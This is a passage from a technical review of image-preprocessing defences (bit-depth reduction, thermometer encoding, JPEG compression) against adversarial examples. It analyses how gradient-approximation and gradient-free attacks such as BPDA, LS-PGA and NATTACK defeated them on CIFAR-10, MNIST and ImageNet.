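Rounding therefore erases about 78% of the attacker's changes and makes the other 22% more than four times as large, so the average shift is the same as without the defence. This holds for any number of levels k, as long as the budget is no more than half the spacing between levels, because there are k − 1 thresholds and each jump is 1/(k − 1). With 2 levels, for example, 3.1% of values can cross the threshold, and each jumps by 1.

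For the linear unit described earlier, with 3,072 inputs and an average weight of m, about 670 input values jump by 0.143 and the sum grows by about 95m, as it did without rounding. A deep network isn't linear, so its loss may respond differently to a few large changes than to many small ones. But this calculation gives no reason to expect rounding to protect the network on average.

Under an ℓ2 budget, rounding can even help the attacker, who can leave most values alone and change only those closest to a threshold. Pushing every value within a distance d of a threshold just across it gives a mean squared change of d³/(3 × 0.143). If the budget is a root-mean-square change of 0.005, setting this equal to 0.005² gives d ≈ 0.022, so about 15% of values cross and the average shift after rounding is 0.022. Without rounding, the same budget allows an average shift of only 0.005.

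### The attack with the identity

Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction by treating it as the identity function on the backward pass. The 0% accuracy they report for input transformations is for the strongest of the five defences that Guo and colleagues tested, against which the attack could force any chosen label. Athalye and colleagues give no separate figure for bit-depth reduction.

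They also describe the budget inconsistently, giving a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the table of results. The smaller figure is more plausible, because Guo and colleagues divide the length of the change by the length of the image, and the budget was 0.01 on that scale. For an image with typical values around 0.5, this corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.005.

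In *Thermometer Encoding* (2017), Buckman and colleagues had already tested rounding as a baseline for their vector encoding. They trained a CIFAR-10 network normally on images rounded to 16 levels and attacked it with seven steps at ε = 0.031. Its accuracy was 3.57%, compared with 1.66% for a network without rounding. After adversarial training, accuracy was 42.09% with rounding and 41.78% without.

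It is unclear how they got a gradient through the rounding. The results appear under the joint heading "PGD/LS-PGA", but the paper describes LS-PGA, their own attack, only for vector encodings, which leaves PGD. With the true derivative of the rounding, PGD would have received a gradient of zero and left accuracy close to the clean figure of 93.49%. They probably passed the gradient through the rounding unchanged, which would make this an identity BPDA attack from before BPDA was named.

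### What the number of levels changes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number of levels and attacked each version with BPDA. Their surrogate is a weighted average of the levels c₁ to c_k, in which nearby levels count for more:

s(x) = Σₜ cₜ · e^(−a|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ e^(−a|x − cₜ|)

As a grows, this smooth curve approaches the real staircase. Its slope is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so PGD should take the same steps as it would with the identity function.

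The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a normally trained network with an attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. For the last two columns, they trained the network further on rounded images.

| Levels | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Clean, retrained | Under attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 94.81% | 6.10% |
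| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% |

Fewer levels give higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. The retrained networks with 2 and 8 levels look moderately robust, but only at this small budget, and the robust accuracy figures are upper bounds. With 2 levels and evenly spread values, the attacker can flip only about 24 of the 3,072 values, and each flip covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Gradients are poor predictors of the effect of such large jumps, so BPDA is most likely to miss adversarial examples here.

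Rounding hardly changed the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network at the usual budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 45.50% without rounding and between 46.80% and 47.20% with 8, 16 or 32 levels. A slightly less effective attack could explain the difference.

### The exception: handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues found that rounding MNIST pixels to 2 levels raised a normally trained network's accuracy from 0% to 75.39% under an attack with ε = 0.3. Clean accuracy dropped only from 99.17% to 98.76%. With an adversarially trained network, rounding raised robust accuracy from 92.72% to 97.32%.

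The threshold arithmetic assumed evenly spread values, but nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. If the attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, it still rounds to 0, and a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 still rounds to 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can round differently after the attack. Chen and colleagues counted 47 such pixels out of 784, or 6%, in the median image. Even if all 47 flipped the way the attacker wanted, the average shift across the image would be 0.06, compared with a possible 0.3 for evenly spread values.

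The levels must also be far apart for rounding to help. With 16 levels, an attacker can raise a black pixel by at least four levels within the same budget, and the accuracy of the normally trained 16-level network in *Thermometer Encoding* fell to 0% on MNIST. Rounding to 1 bit also doesn't help when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. In tests by Xu and colleagues, accuracy stayed at 0% against an attack of this kind.

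Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, has the same format as MNIST, but the results were much less favourable. At ε = 0.1, rounding to 2 levels raised the normal network's robust accuracy from 0% to 38.07% but reduced its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. It lowered both accuracies for the adversarially trained network.

### When rounding provably works

Chen and colleagues treat rounding as sorting pixels into clusters, each represented by one value, called a codeword. They prove that the defence works in an idealised case where the true codewords lie at least a distance Γ apart and every natural pixel lies within Γ/8 of one of them. In this case, the defender estimates the codewords from the training images with an error of at most ν, where ν is less than Γ/16, and the attacker may move each pixel by up to 5ν.

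In the proof, the attacked pixel is less than 2Γ/16 + 5Γ/16 = 7Γ/16 from its true codeword. The estimation error adds less than Γ/16, so the pixel is less than Γ/2 from the estimate of that codeword. Every other estimate is more than Γ/2 away, so the pixel rounds to the same codeword as before. The classifier then only has to tolerate the estimation error ν, which is a fifth of the attacker's budget.

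The same idea can prove that a particular image is safe. The defender lists the codewords each pixel could reach within the budget and runs the classifier on every combination. If the classifier is right every time, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever gradient the attacker uses. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of the test images at ε = 0.1, more than the 94.18% they cite as the best earlier result.

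The proof certifies 69.01% of images at ε = 0.15 but only 4.31% at ε = 0.3, where nearly all images had more than 2²⁵ combinations (about 34 million), too many to check. The evidence for the robust accuracies of 75.39% and 97.32% at ε = 0.3 is therefore almost entirely the failure of one attack.

### Why photographs don't fit the theory

The CIFAR-10 training images contain about four million colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clearly separated clusters among them. Many pixels therefore lie close to a boundary wherever the defender places the codewords. With 300 codewords, the median image could become any of about 300²⁷⁶ rounded images within the budget, equivalent to a choice of between four and five codewords for each of its 1,024 pixels. For MNIST, the corresponding number of rounded images is 2⁴⁷.

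An attacker may be able to reach many images without any of them fooling the classifier. Chen and colleagues therefore also assume that a normally trained network changes its answer within a tiny distance of most images, as its failure under small attacks suggests. They illustrate the resulting dilemma with single-pixel images, whose range from 0 to 1 is cut into m narrow stripes that belong alternately to two classes. If there are far fewer codewords than stripes, rounding merges the classes and lowers clean accuracy. If there are about as many, neighbouring codewords are so close that the attacker can easily move the pixel from one to the next. This argument shows what is likely, but it is not a proof like the one for separated clusters.

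Evenly spaced levels don't depend on which colours occur in the data, so Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the codewords (the colours that pixels are rounded to) to suit the data. One method picks the most common colour in the training images, removes all colours near it, and repeats. With 300 codewords, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network kept 91.30% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was only 7.60%, compared with 4.20% without rounding. A standard clustering method, k-medoids, did about as well, at 8.56% under attack. Using 50 codewords raised accuracy under attack to 12.50%, but clean accuracy fell to 67.70%.

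## Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a string of zeros and ones, which the classifier reads in place of the number. With l levels and a value x between 0 and 1, bit k of the string is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise (k = 1, …, l)

With ten levels, x = 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest, so its code is 1111110000. A value of 0.68 has the same code, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the ones and zeros and writes 0.66 as 0000001111, which carries the same information. The main experiments use 16 levels, so a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers becomes 49,152 bits.

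Buckman and colleagues also tested one-hot encoding, which sets a single bit to mark the level, so that 0.66 becomes 0000001000. Any two one-hot codes are the same distance apart (√2), so the network has to learn that 0.66 is closer to 0.71 than to 0.13. Thermometer codes that are j levels apart differ in j bits, which preserves the order of the colours.

### The case against linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so that thousands of tiny changes add up. Thermometer encoding is meant to break this linearity. An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel value by a weight w, so raising the value by 0.05 always adds 0.05w. With thermometer encoding, each bit has its own weight. A value of 0.66 contributes w₁ + … + w₆, and raising it to 0.71 adds w₇, which training can make large, negative or zero. The first layer can therefore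 learn a staircase function of the pixel value with steps of any height.

Rounding to one number doesn't allow this, because all its steps have the same height, so the result still follows a straight line over longer distances. Even when the encoding discards nothing, as with 256 levels for an 8-bit image, it changes what the network can learn. Other ways of making networks less linear, such as quadratic units, had proved hard to train and reduced accuracy on clean images.

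On MNIST the network seemed to use this freedom as intended. After adversarial training, the function it had learned was almost flat near black and white, so changes of up to 0.3 to such pixels barely affected the input to the next layer. But in a separate test at increasing budgets, accuracy collapsed as soon as the attack's budget exceeded the one used in training, whereas ordinary networks lost accuracy more gradually.

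The encoding does little to limit what the attacker can change, so any protection has to come from how the network responds to the flipped bits. With 16 levels the thresholds are 0.0625 apart, and a budget of 0.031 lets a value move within a window 0.062 wide, so it can cross at most one threshold. If values are spread evenly, about 93% of them can cross one, so the attacker can flip one bit for roughly 2,860 of the 3,072 values.

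### Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent

Ordinary PGD can't pass a gradient through the encoding, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attacks to test the defence and to supply examples for adversarial training. The stronger attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), searches over blends of codes and converts the result to a valid code at the end.

1. For each colour value, find the levels that the attacker can reach within ε.
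2. Give each reachable level b a random starting score u_b, called a logit, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Give unreachable levels a score of −∞.
3. Convert the scores to weights that add up to 1: p_b = e^(u_b/T) / Σ_c e^(u_c/T). The temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread.
4. Blend the codes of the levels in these proportions, z = Σ_b p_b · τ_b, and run the network on z.
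5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and move each score a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Change T, so that the blend moves closer to a single code, and return to step 3.
7. After the last step, choose the level with the highest score for each colour value and give the network its real code.

For a value of 0.68, with ten levels and a budget of 0.031, the attacker can reach values from 0.649 to 0.711, which are encoded as either 1111110000 or 1111111000. If these codes have scores of 0.4 and −0.2 and T is 1, their weights are 0.65 and 0.35. The network then receives six ones, a seventh bit of 0.35 and three zeros. If the loss rises with the seventh bit, gradient steps raise the second score and lower the first until the second is higher.

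On CIFAR-10, LS-PGA took seven steps of size 0.01 from one random start. Mądry and colleagues also used seven PGD steps for adversarial training. The text describes the temperature T as decaying, but the printed rule multiplies it by 1.2 at each step, which would increase T and make the blends more even.

### The claimed robustness

*Thermometer Encoding* claims in its abstract to raise the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00%, the figure from Mądry and colleagues, to 79.16%. The table gives the paper's own results at ε = 0.031. The paper used gradient attacks on the pixels against ordinary networks and the discrete attacks against encoded networks.

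| Network | Clean | One step | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.29% | 46.15% | 1.66% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 87.67% | 59.7% | 41.78% |
| One-hot | 93.26% | 52.07% | 53.11% |
| One-hot, adversarially trained | 88.67% | 68.76% | 67.83% |
| Thermometer | 94.22% | 48.50% | 50.50% |
| Thermometer, adversarially trained | 89.88% | 80.96% | 79.16% |

Thermometer encoding appeared to give 50.50% robust accuracy without adversarial training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Combined with adversarial training, it was more accurate on clean images than adversarial training alone. The gain on MNIST was much smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30% with one-hot encoding. Simple rounding reached 94.23%.

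The last two columns should have raised doubts, because an attack that does no better with more steps is probably stuck. Against the ordinary network without adversarial training, going from one step to seven reduced accuracy from 46.15% to 1.66%. Against the encoded networks, the extra six steps hardly reduced accuracy, and without adversarial training accuracy was slightly higher after seven steps than after one.

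### The warning from transferred examples

Adversarial examples made on other networks were clearer evidence that LS-PGA, the direct attack, was weak. Examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67.96%, and those from a one-hot network cut it to 67.43%. Even examples from a separately trained thermometer network did slightly better than LS-PGA, cutting accuracy to 77.68%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one working from a different model, so LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples within the budget.

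The gap depended on the number of levels. All the networks in the next table were adversarially trained, and the transferred examples came from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

| Levels | Clean | LS-PGA | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.47% | 61.88% | 72.96% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 67.23% | 71.11% |
| 16 | 89.88% | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 90.30% | 72.91% | 59.32% |
| 64 | 89.95% | 69.37% | 51.82% |

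With 4 or 8 levels the direct attack was stronger, as expected. From 16 levels upwards it was weaker, and with 64 levels the gap was more than 17 points. Since robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy measured under any attack, the 64-level network was at best 1.82 points above the earlier record of 50.00%. For the 16-level network, the paper's own results already ruled out the headline figure of 79.16%.

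The largest gap was on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the adversarially trained thermometer network was 94.77% accurate under LS-PGA but only 48.67% accurate on transferred examples. The encoding can't fully explain this gap, because the ordinary adversarially trained network also did worse on transferred examples (46.77%) than under direct PGD (59.63%). On CIFAR-100, direct attacks were stronger than transferred examples for both encodings.

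Athalye and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 transfer result as evidence that the encoding shatters gradients instead of making the network less linear.

### A ramp for each bit

Since the identity doesn't fit an encoding with many bits per colour value, Athalye and colleagues gave each bit a ramp of its own:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the ramps have the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding each value up gives 1111110000, the correct code. The paper prints "floor" (rounding down), which would give all zeros for every possible colour, since x − k/l is always less than 1. This error doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slopes of the ramps.

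A ramp has slope 1 where x is above its threshold and slope 0 where x is below it. Only the bits that are already 1 therefore pass a gradient, and the derivative for the pixel is the sum of theirs:

∂L/∂x ≈ Σ ∂L/∂τₖ over all k with k/l < x

For a value of 0.66 the sum covers bits 1 to 6, and its sign decides whether PGD moves the pixel up or down.

The ramps approximate the encoding's values poorly. The sixth ramp is 0.06 where the real bit is 1. If the attacker also used the ramps on the forward pass, a network trained on zeros and ones would receive inputs unlike any in its training data. This probably explains why Athalye and colleagues found that version of the attack many times less effective.

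The surrogates' slopes are imperfect too. A pixel's gradient is a sum that gives equal weight to all its lit bits, although a small budget lets the attacker flip only the bit next to the pixel's value. Raising the pixel flips the first unlit bit, which the sum leaves out. Suppose a pixel at 0.68 has six lit bits, and the loss rises with each of them but falls with the seventh. The surrogate's gradient is then positive, so the attacker raises the pixel, which switches on the seventh bit and lowers the loss. And with 16 levels, a pixel below 0.0625 has no lit bits, so its gradient is zero and PGD never moves it. The method can only work well if neighbouring bits tend to affect the loss in the same direction, which is plausible for a code that preserves the order of the colours.

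### What the attack left

These imperfections made no difference against a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training. LS-PGA had reduced its accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031, but BPDA reduced it to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues saw no measurable improvement in robustness over an undefended network.

For the adversarially trained version, they first reproduced the claim, measuring 80% accuracy under LS-PGA. BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in their tests, so adding the encoding weakened the defence. Wiyatno and colleagues accordingly list thermometer encoding among the defences that rely on gradient masking. Four years after the attack, Google received a US patent, *Increasing Security of Neural Networks by Discretizing Neural Network Inputs*, which names Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues (2022) as inventors.

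### How a weak attack spoils adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to minimise the loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget. In practice it minimises the loss on the image that the training attack finds, and here that attack was LS-PGA.

Training can lower that loss in two ways. The network can become less sensitive to small changes, which is the aim, or it can change so that LS-PGA no longer finds the images that would fool it. The loss does not distinguish between them. PGD on an ordinary network usually finds images close to the worst case, so the network has little opportunity to lower the loss in the second way. A weak attack gives it much more opportunity, and the network can keep its high clean accuracy because it never trains on the hardest images. The thermometer network's unusually high clean accuracy fits this pattern, as does the earlier finding that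 networks trained on large single-step attacks gain no robustness to PGD.

Training against LS-PGA raised accuracy under BPDA from 0% to 30%, but training an ordinary network against PGD gives greater robustness.

Athalye and colleagues offer this explanation for the 30% but did not test it by training a thermometer network on BPDA examples. Another explanation, that the encoding discards information the network needs, is unlikely because a 16-level code carries at least as much information as a colour rounded to 16 levels, and Chen and colleagues found that rounding left the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network at about 47%. Separate weights for each bit may also make the network easier to fool, however it is trained, and this is harder to rule out.

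### Why LS-PGA was weak

BPDA and transferred examples both found adversarial images that LS-PGA missed, which shows that LS-PGA was a weak attack. The experiments don't show why it was weak, and Athalye and colleagues only call it "comparatively weak".

One likely cause is that LS-PGA runs the network on blended codes. The network trained on zeros and ones, so its gradient at a bit value of 0.35 may poorly predict the effect of flipping that bit. The attack may also raise the loss on a blend but lose that gain when it converts the blend to a real code. This is much the same mistake as using a surrogate on both the forward and backward passes.

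However, Buckman and colleagues had also tried an attack without blends, Discrete Gradient Ascent, and found it weaker than LS-PGA in every case. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which reachable level would raise the loss most, and switches the pixel to that level's code. It keeps no unrounded copy of the image in which small steps could add up, so a pixel can jump back and forth between two levels. The printed formula for estimating the change in loss also has the wrong sign for an attack that raises the loss. If the program had the same error, the comparison is weak evidence about blends.

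The step size may also have been too small. Two random starting scores differ by 1.13 on average. Seven steps of 0.01 can reverse that difference only if the gradients of the two scores differ by about 16, which is large for one colour value among thousands. If the program followed the printed formula, the random starting scores would have determined most of the final image.

The MNIST results count against this explanation. 40 steps of LS-PGA reduced the accuracy of a thermometer network without adversarial training to 0%, so the attack was clearly able to search. Against adversarially trained networks, the attack left accuracy at 93.74% with a step size of 1 and 93.88% with 0.001. Buckman and colleagues concluded that the step size was not critical, but the attack could also have failed at both settings for some other reason. They also showed that the loss levels off by step 40, but this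 would happen whether the attack had found the worst image or was stuck.

### Attacks that never differentiate the encoding

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) replaced the entire defended classifier with a differentiable imitation. Their attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights or that it has a defence, but can submit images and see the logits, the scores the classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities.

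They attacked the adversarially trained thermometer network that Athalye and colleagues had released. They made eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set with increasing amounts of random noise, recorded the network's logits for each image, and trained a substitute network to reproduce them. The substitute could learn from the noisy copies how the logits change around each image, including across the encoding's thresholds. They then followed the substitute's gradient, checking at every step whether the image fooled the real network.

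With four substitutes trained on different noise levels, the attack succeeded on all 100 images tested and took 69 seconds per image. With a single substitute, it succeeded on 96% to 99% of images but needed larger changes. In a separate test on MNIST, leaving out the noise roughly doubled the size of the changes needed.

These success rates are not comparable with the 30% accuracy under BPDA, because many of the successful images must have been outside the defence's budget of ε = 0.031. The average ℓ2 distance from the original was 2.79 with four substitutes, while an image within that budget can be at most 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.72 away. Hashemi and colleagues showed that an attacker can find a useful direction without knowing about the encoding, but did not show how robust the network is at ε = 0.031.

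A later attack, *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), did keep to the budget. It searches without any gradient from the network. At each step, it draws 300 candidate images from a normal distribution, adjusts them to lie within the budget and measures the loss of each. It then shifts the centre of the distribution towards the more successful candidates, for up to 600 steps. For a mid-grey pixel, the candidates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is most of the distance between two neighbouring thresholds. Their losses therefore reflect the effect of flipped bits, which the exact derivative cannot capture.

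Li and colleagues ran their attack on the released models at ε = 0.031 and counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The last column shows their success rates converted to accuracy over all images.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | BPDA | 100% | 0% |
| Thermometer | NATTACK | 100% | 0% |
| Thermometer, adversarially trained | BPDA | 76.1% | about 21% |
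| Thermometer, adversarially trained | NATTACK | 91.2% | about 8% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | NATTACK | 47.9% | about 45% |

The 30% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues reported was thus still far too high. Li and colleagues measured only 21% when they ran the released BPDA code, and their paper doesn't explain the difference. The gap between BPDA and NATTACK may come from the weaknesses of the ramp surrogate, which ignores the next bit to switch on. Under NATTACK, the combined defence falls about 37 points short of adversarial training alone, instead of 17.

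Some attacks that don't need the network's gradients fail here. ZOO, which estimates derivatives by changing individual pixels very slightly, had a 0% success rate against both thermometer networks, presumably because such changes almost never flip a bit. An older method that also estimates gradients from random samples reached 42.3% against the adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues raised this to 90.9% by changing how it kept candidates within the budget, represented pixel values and scaled the losses.

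## JPEG compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value separately. JPEG also discards information by rounding, but it rounds frequency coefficients, which measure how strongly a small block of pixels follows various wave patterns. In this defence, the preprocessor g compresses and then decompresses the image before the classifier receives it.

### From pixels to rounded frequencies

JPEG works as follows.

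1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour channels.
2. Halve the width and height of the colour channels by averaging squares of 2 by 2 pixels.
3. Subtract 128 from every value and cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8.
4. Apply the cosine transform, which expresses each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat surface to a fine checkerboard. The weights are called coefficients.
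5. Divide each coefficient by its entry in a quantisation table and round the result to the nearest integer.
6. To decompress, multiply the integers by the same table entries and undo steps 4 to 1.

The coefficient for the pattern with frequencies u and v (each from 0 to 7) is

C(u,v) = ¼ · α(u) · α(v) · Σ b(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where b(x,y) is the value at position (x,y) in the block, and α is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 otherwise. This is only a sum with fixed weights, so gradients pass through it easily, as they do through the colour conversion and the averaging. The rounding in step 5 is what stops them.

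The table has larger entries for finer patterns, which people notice less. At quality 50, the brightness entries are at most 16 for the coarsest patterns and around 100 for the finest. For any other quality q, the encoder multiplies the table by 50/q if q is below 50 and by 2 − q/50 if q is above 50. Quality 75 therefore halves the entries and quality 25 doubles them.

If a coefficient is 55 and its table entry is 40, the quotient is 1.375, which rounds to 1 and decompresses to 40. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 58, the quotient is 1.45 and the result is still 40. At 61, the quotient is 1.525, which rounds to 2 and decompresses to 80, so increasing the coefficient by 6 increases the result by 40.

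If an attacker changes every brightness value in a block by ε, the root-mean-square change in the 64 coefficients is also ε, because the transform preserves the sum of squares. By matching the signs of the changes to one pattern, the attacker can move that pattern's coefficient by 6.6ε to 8ε, depending on the pattern.

In photographs, the coefficients of fine patterns are mostly close to 0. At quality 75, the quantization table entries for the finest patterns are about 50, so a coefficient at 0 must change by about 25 to avoid being rounded back to 0. These coefficients are far from any rounding threshold, like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. If each pixel can change by at most ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale, a coefficient can change by at most 8, and compression erases the change. With ε = 5, an attacker can change any coefficient by at least 33, which is enough to cross the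 threshold. The coarsest patterns have entries of only 5 to 8 and their coefficients take many different values, so JPEG protects them little better than bit-depth reduction protects a photograph. An attacker who knows about the compression can put more of the perturbation into these patterns.

### Why JPEG looked promising

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that most image classifiers learn from JPEG files. An adversarial change probably moves an image away from the kind that JPEG produces, so they hoped that compressing the image again would move it back. They attacked an ImageNet network with a single gradient step and then compressed the resulting images at quality 75.

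| Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | – |
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Dziugaite and colleagues checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to the attacked images at the smallest budget, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy was 7%, compared with 48% after JPEG compression, so the recovery depended on where JPEG makes its changes. But they concluded that compression was not a practical solution, because it recovered too little accuracy at the two larger budgets.

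Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, were more optimistic. JPEG discards details that people can't see, and adversarial changes are usually invisible too. They "vaccinated" a network by retraining it on compressed images, once at each of nine quality settings from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks voted on the image at all nine settings, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 28.97% to 79.57% against a single gradient step with ε = 0.02, and from 27.44% to 82.71% against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. On German traffic signs, accuracy under the single-step attack (ε = 0.08) rose from 41.00% to 73.37%.

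These tests used transfer attacks, which targeted the original network without compression. Das and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks one at a time, but not the whole system of compression and voting. They suggested that if an attacker learned of the scheme, the defender could switch to a different combination of quality settings.

### Two surrogates for the codec

Athalye and colleagues replaced the whole process of compression and decompression with the identity on the backward pass. An attacker could instead replace only the rounding, which sounds more precise but makes hardly any difference. Write T for the colour conversion and cosine transform together, and Q for multiplication by the table entries. Without the colour averaging, the derivative of JPEG is

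J = T⁻¹ · Q · R · Q⁻¹ · T

where R contains the slopes of the rounding function. The true slopes are 0, which makes J zero. If the attacker sets them all to 1, Q cancels Q⁻¹, T⁻¹ cancels T, and J is the identity. The two versions differ only in how they treat the averaging of colours and the clipping of pixel values to the valid range.

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had already attacked JPEG with a different surrogate. They replaced rounding, written ⌊x⌉, with

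r(x) = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

whose derivative is

r′(x) = 3 · (x − ⌊x⌉)²

For the quotient of 1.375 in the example, r is 1.053 and the slope is 0.42. The slope rises from 0 at each integer to 0.75 halfway between two integers. The function still jumps by 0.75 at each threshold and is smooth only between thresholds, but it never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125.

This surrogate gives more weight to coefficients that are close to a threshold. A fine pattern with a coefficient of 4 and a table entry of 99 has a slope of 0.005, so almost no gradient passes through it. That suits an attacker with a small budget, who could hardly change the coefficient's rounded value anyway. The identity gives every coefficient a slope of 1.

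Shin and Song used their approximation on both the forward and backward passes, so their attack was not BPDA, although they tested the finished images on a real JPEG codec. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses the same rounding formula and points out this difference from BPDA. An attacker could instead run real JPEG on the forward pass and use r′ on the backward pass.

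The attack worked well when it used the right quality setting. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 network with JPEG at quality 50 had a clean accuracy of 64.7%. At ε = 3/255, a ten-step attack that ignored the compression reduced accuracy to 30.4%, while the attack that computed gradients through the differentiable codec reduced it to 0.6%.

*Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks* (Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer, 2018) used a cruder surrogate for JPEG, a blur that averaged brightness over 3 by 3 pixels and colour over 6 by 6. The blur barely improved the attack. With a budget of 16/255, the attack forced a chosen label on 20.5% of images at quality 80, compared with 20.4% when it ignored JPEG. At quality 50, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. Blurring weakens all fine patterns, including strong ones that JPEG preserves, and has no thresholds. The attack also used the blur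 on the forward pass, so it targeted a different model from the real one.

Even a detailed imitation can be inaccurate. Real encoders round the scaled table entries down to integers and limit their range, and decoders clip the pixel values. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) found in *Differentiable JPEG* that earlier versions, including Shin and Song's, left out some of these steps. Adding them brought the output closer to a standard codec's by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 at strong compression, equivalent to reducing the mean squared error by factors of roughly 2 and 9. With BPDA, such errors affect only the gradient. *Differentiable JPEG* also offers a straight-through version.

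### BPDA on four ImageNet networks

As with bit-depth reduction, Athalye and colleagues gave no separate accuracy for JPEG. Seven years later, *DRIFT* did so for four ImageNet networks, using BPDA with EOT, 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The clean accuracies in those results match the ones it lists for JPEG at quality 50.

| Network | Clean, with JPEG | PGD, attacker unaware of JPEG | PGD with BPDA and EOT |
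|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 44.97% | 41.27% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.72% | 37.57% | 0% |
| DeiT-S | 80.95% | 19.05% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.07% | 35.45% | 0% |

AutoAttack, adapted in the same way, also reduced accuracy to 0% on all four. This success must have depended on BPDA, because JPEG at a fixed quality has no randomness for EOT to average out. The paper says BPDA replaces a transformation's gradient with that of the identity or of average pooling (a local blur), but doesn't specify which it used for JPEG.

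Nearly all of the JPEG percentages in *DRIFT* are multiples of 1/189, so the test set probably contained 189 images. If so, a score of 0% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 1.6% under this attack. ResNet-v2 also has a strangely low clean accuracy of 44.97% with JPEG, compared with 84.66% with the paper's own defence. Compression at quality 50 lowered the accuracy of Shin and Song's ResNet-50 by only 6 points. A fault in the setup of ResNet-v2 might explain the gap, but the other three networks have ordinary clean accuracies and also fell to 0%.

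### When the attacker doesn't know the quality setting

The effect of an attack can depend on the quality setting. At quality 50, raising the coefficient from 55 to 61 changes the decompressed value from 40 to 80. At quality 75, where the table entry is 20, both 55 and 61 decompress to 60. At quality 25, where the entry is 80, both decompress to 80. To increase the decompressed value at both quality 50 and quality 75, the attacker has to raise the coefficient above 70, an increase of just over 15 instead of just over 5.

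Shin and Song measured this effect and proposed attacking several settings at once. They computed the loss Lᵢ for no compression and for qualities 75, 50 and 25, and combined the four gradients with the weights

wᵢ = 1 − e^(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Lⱼ)

The settings with the lowest loss, where the image fools the classifier least, get the most weight. For example, two settings with losses of 2 and 0.5 would get weights of 0.18 and 0.82. EOT would instead weight the settings by how likely the defender is to use them.

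The table shows the accuracy that remained after ten steps. Each column is a setting the defender might use.

| Attack designed for | Budget | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | – | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| No JPEG | 1/255 | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Quality 25 | 1/255 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| All four | 1/255 | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
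| No JPEG | 3/255 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Quality 50 | 3/255 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four | 3/255 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

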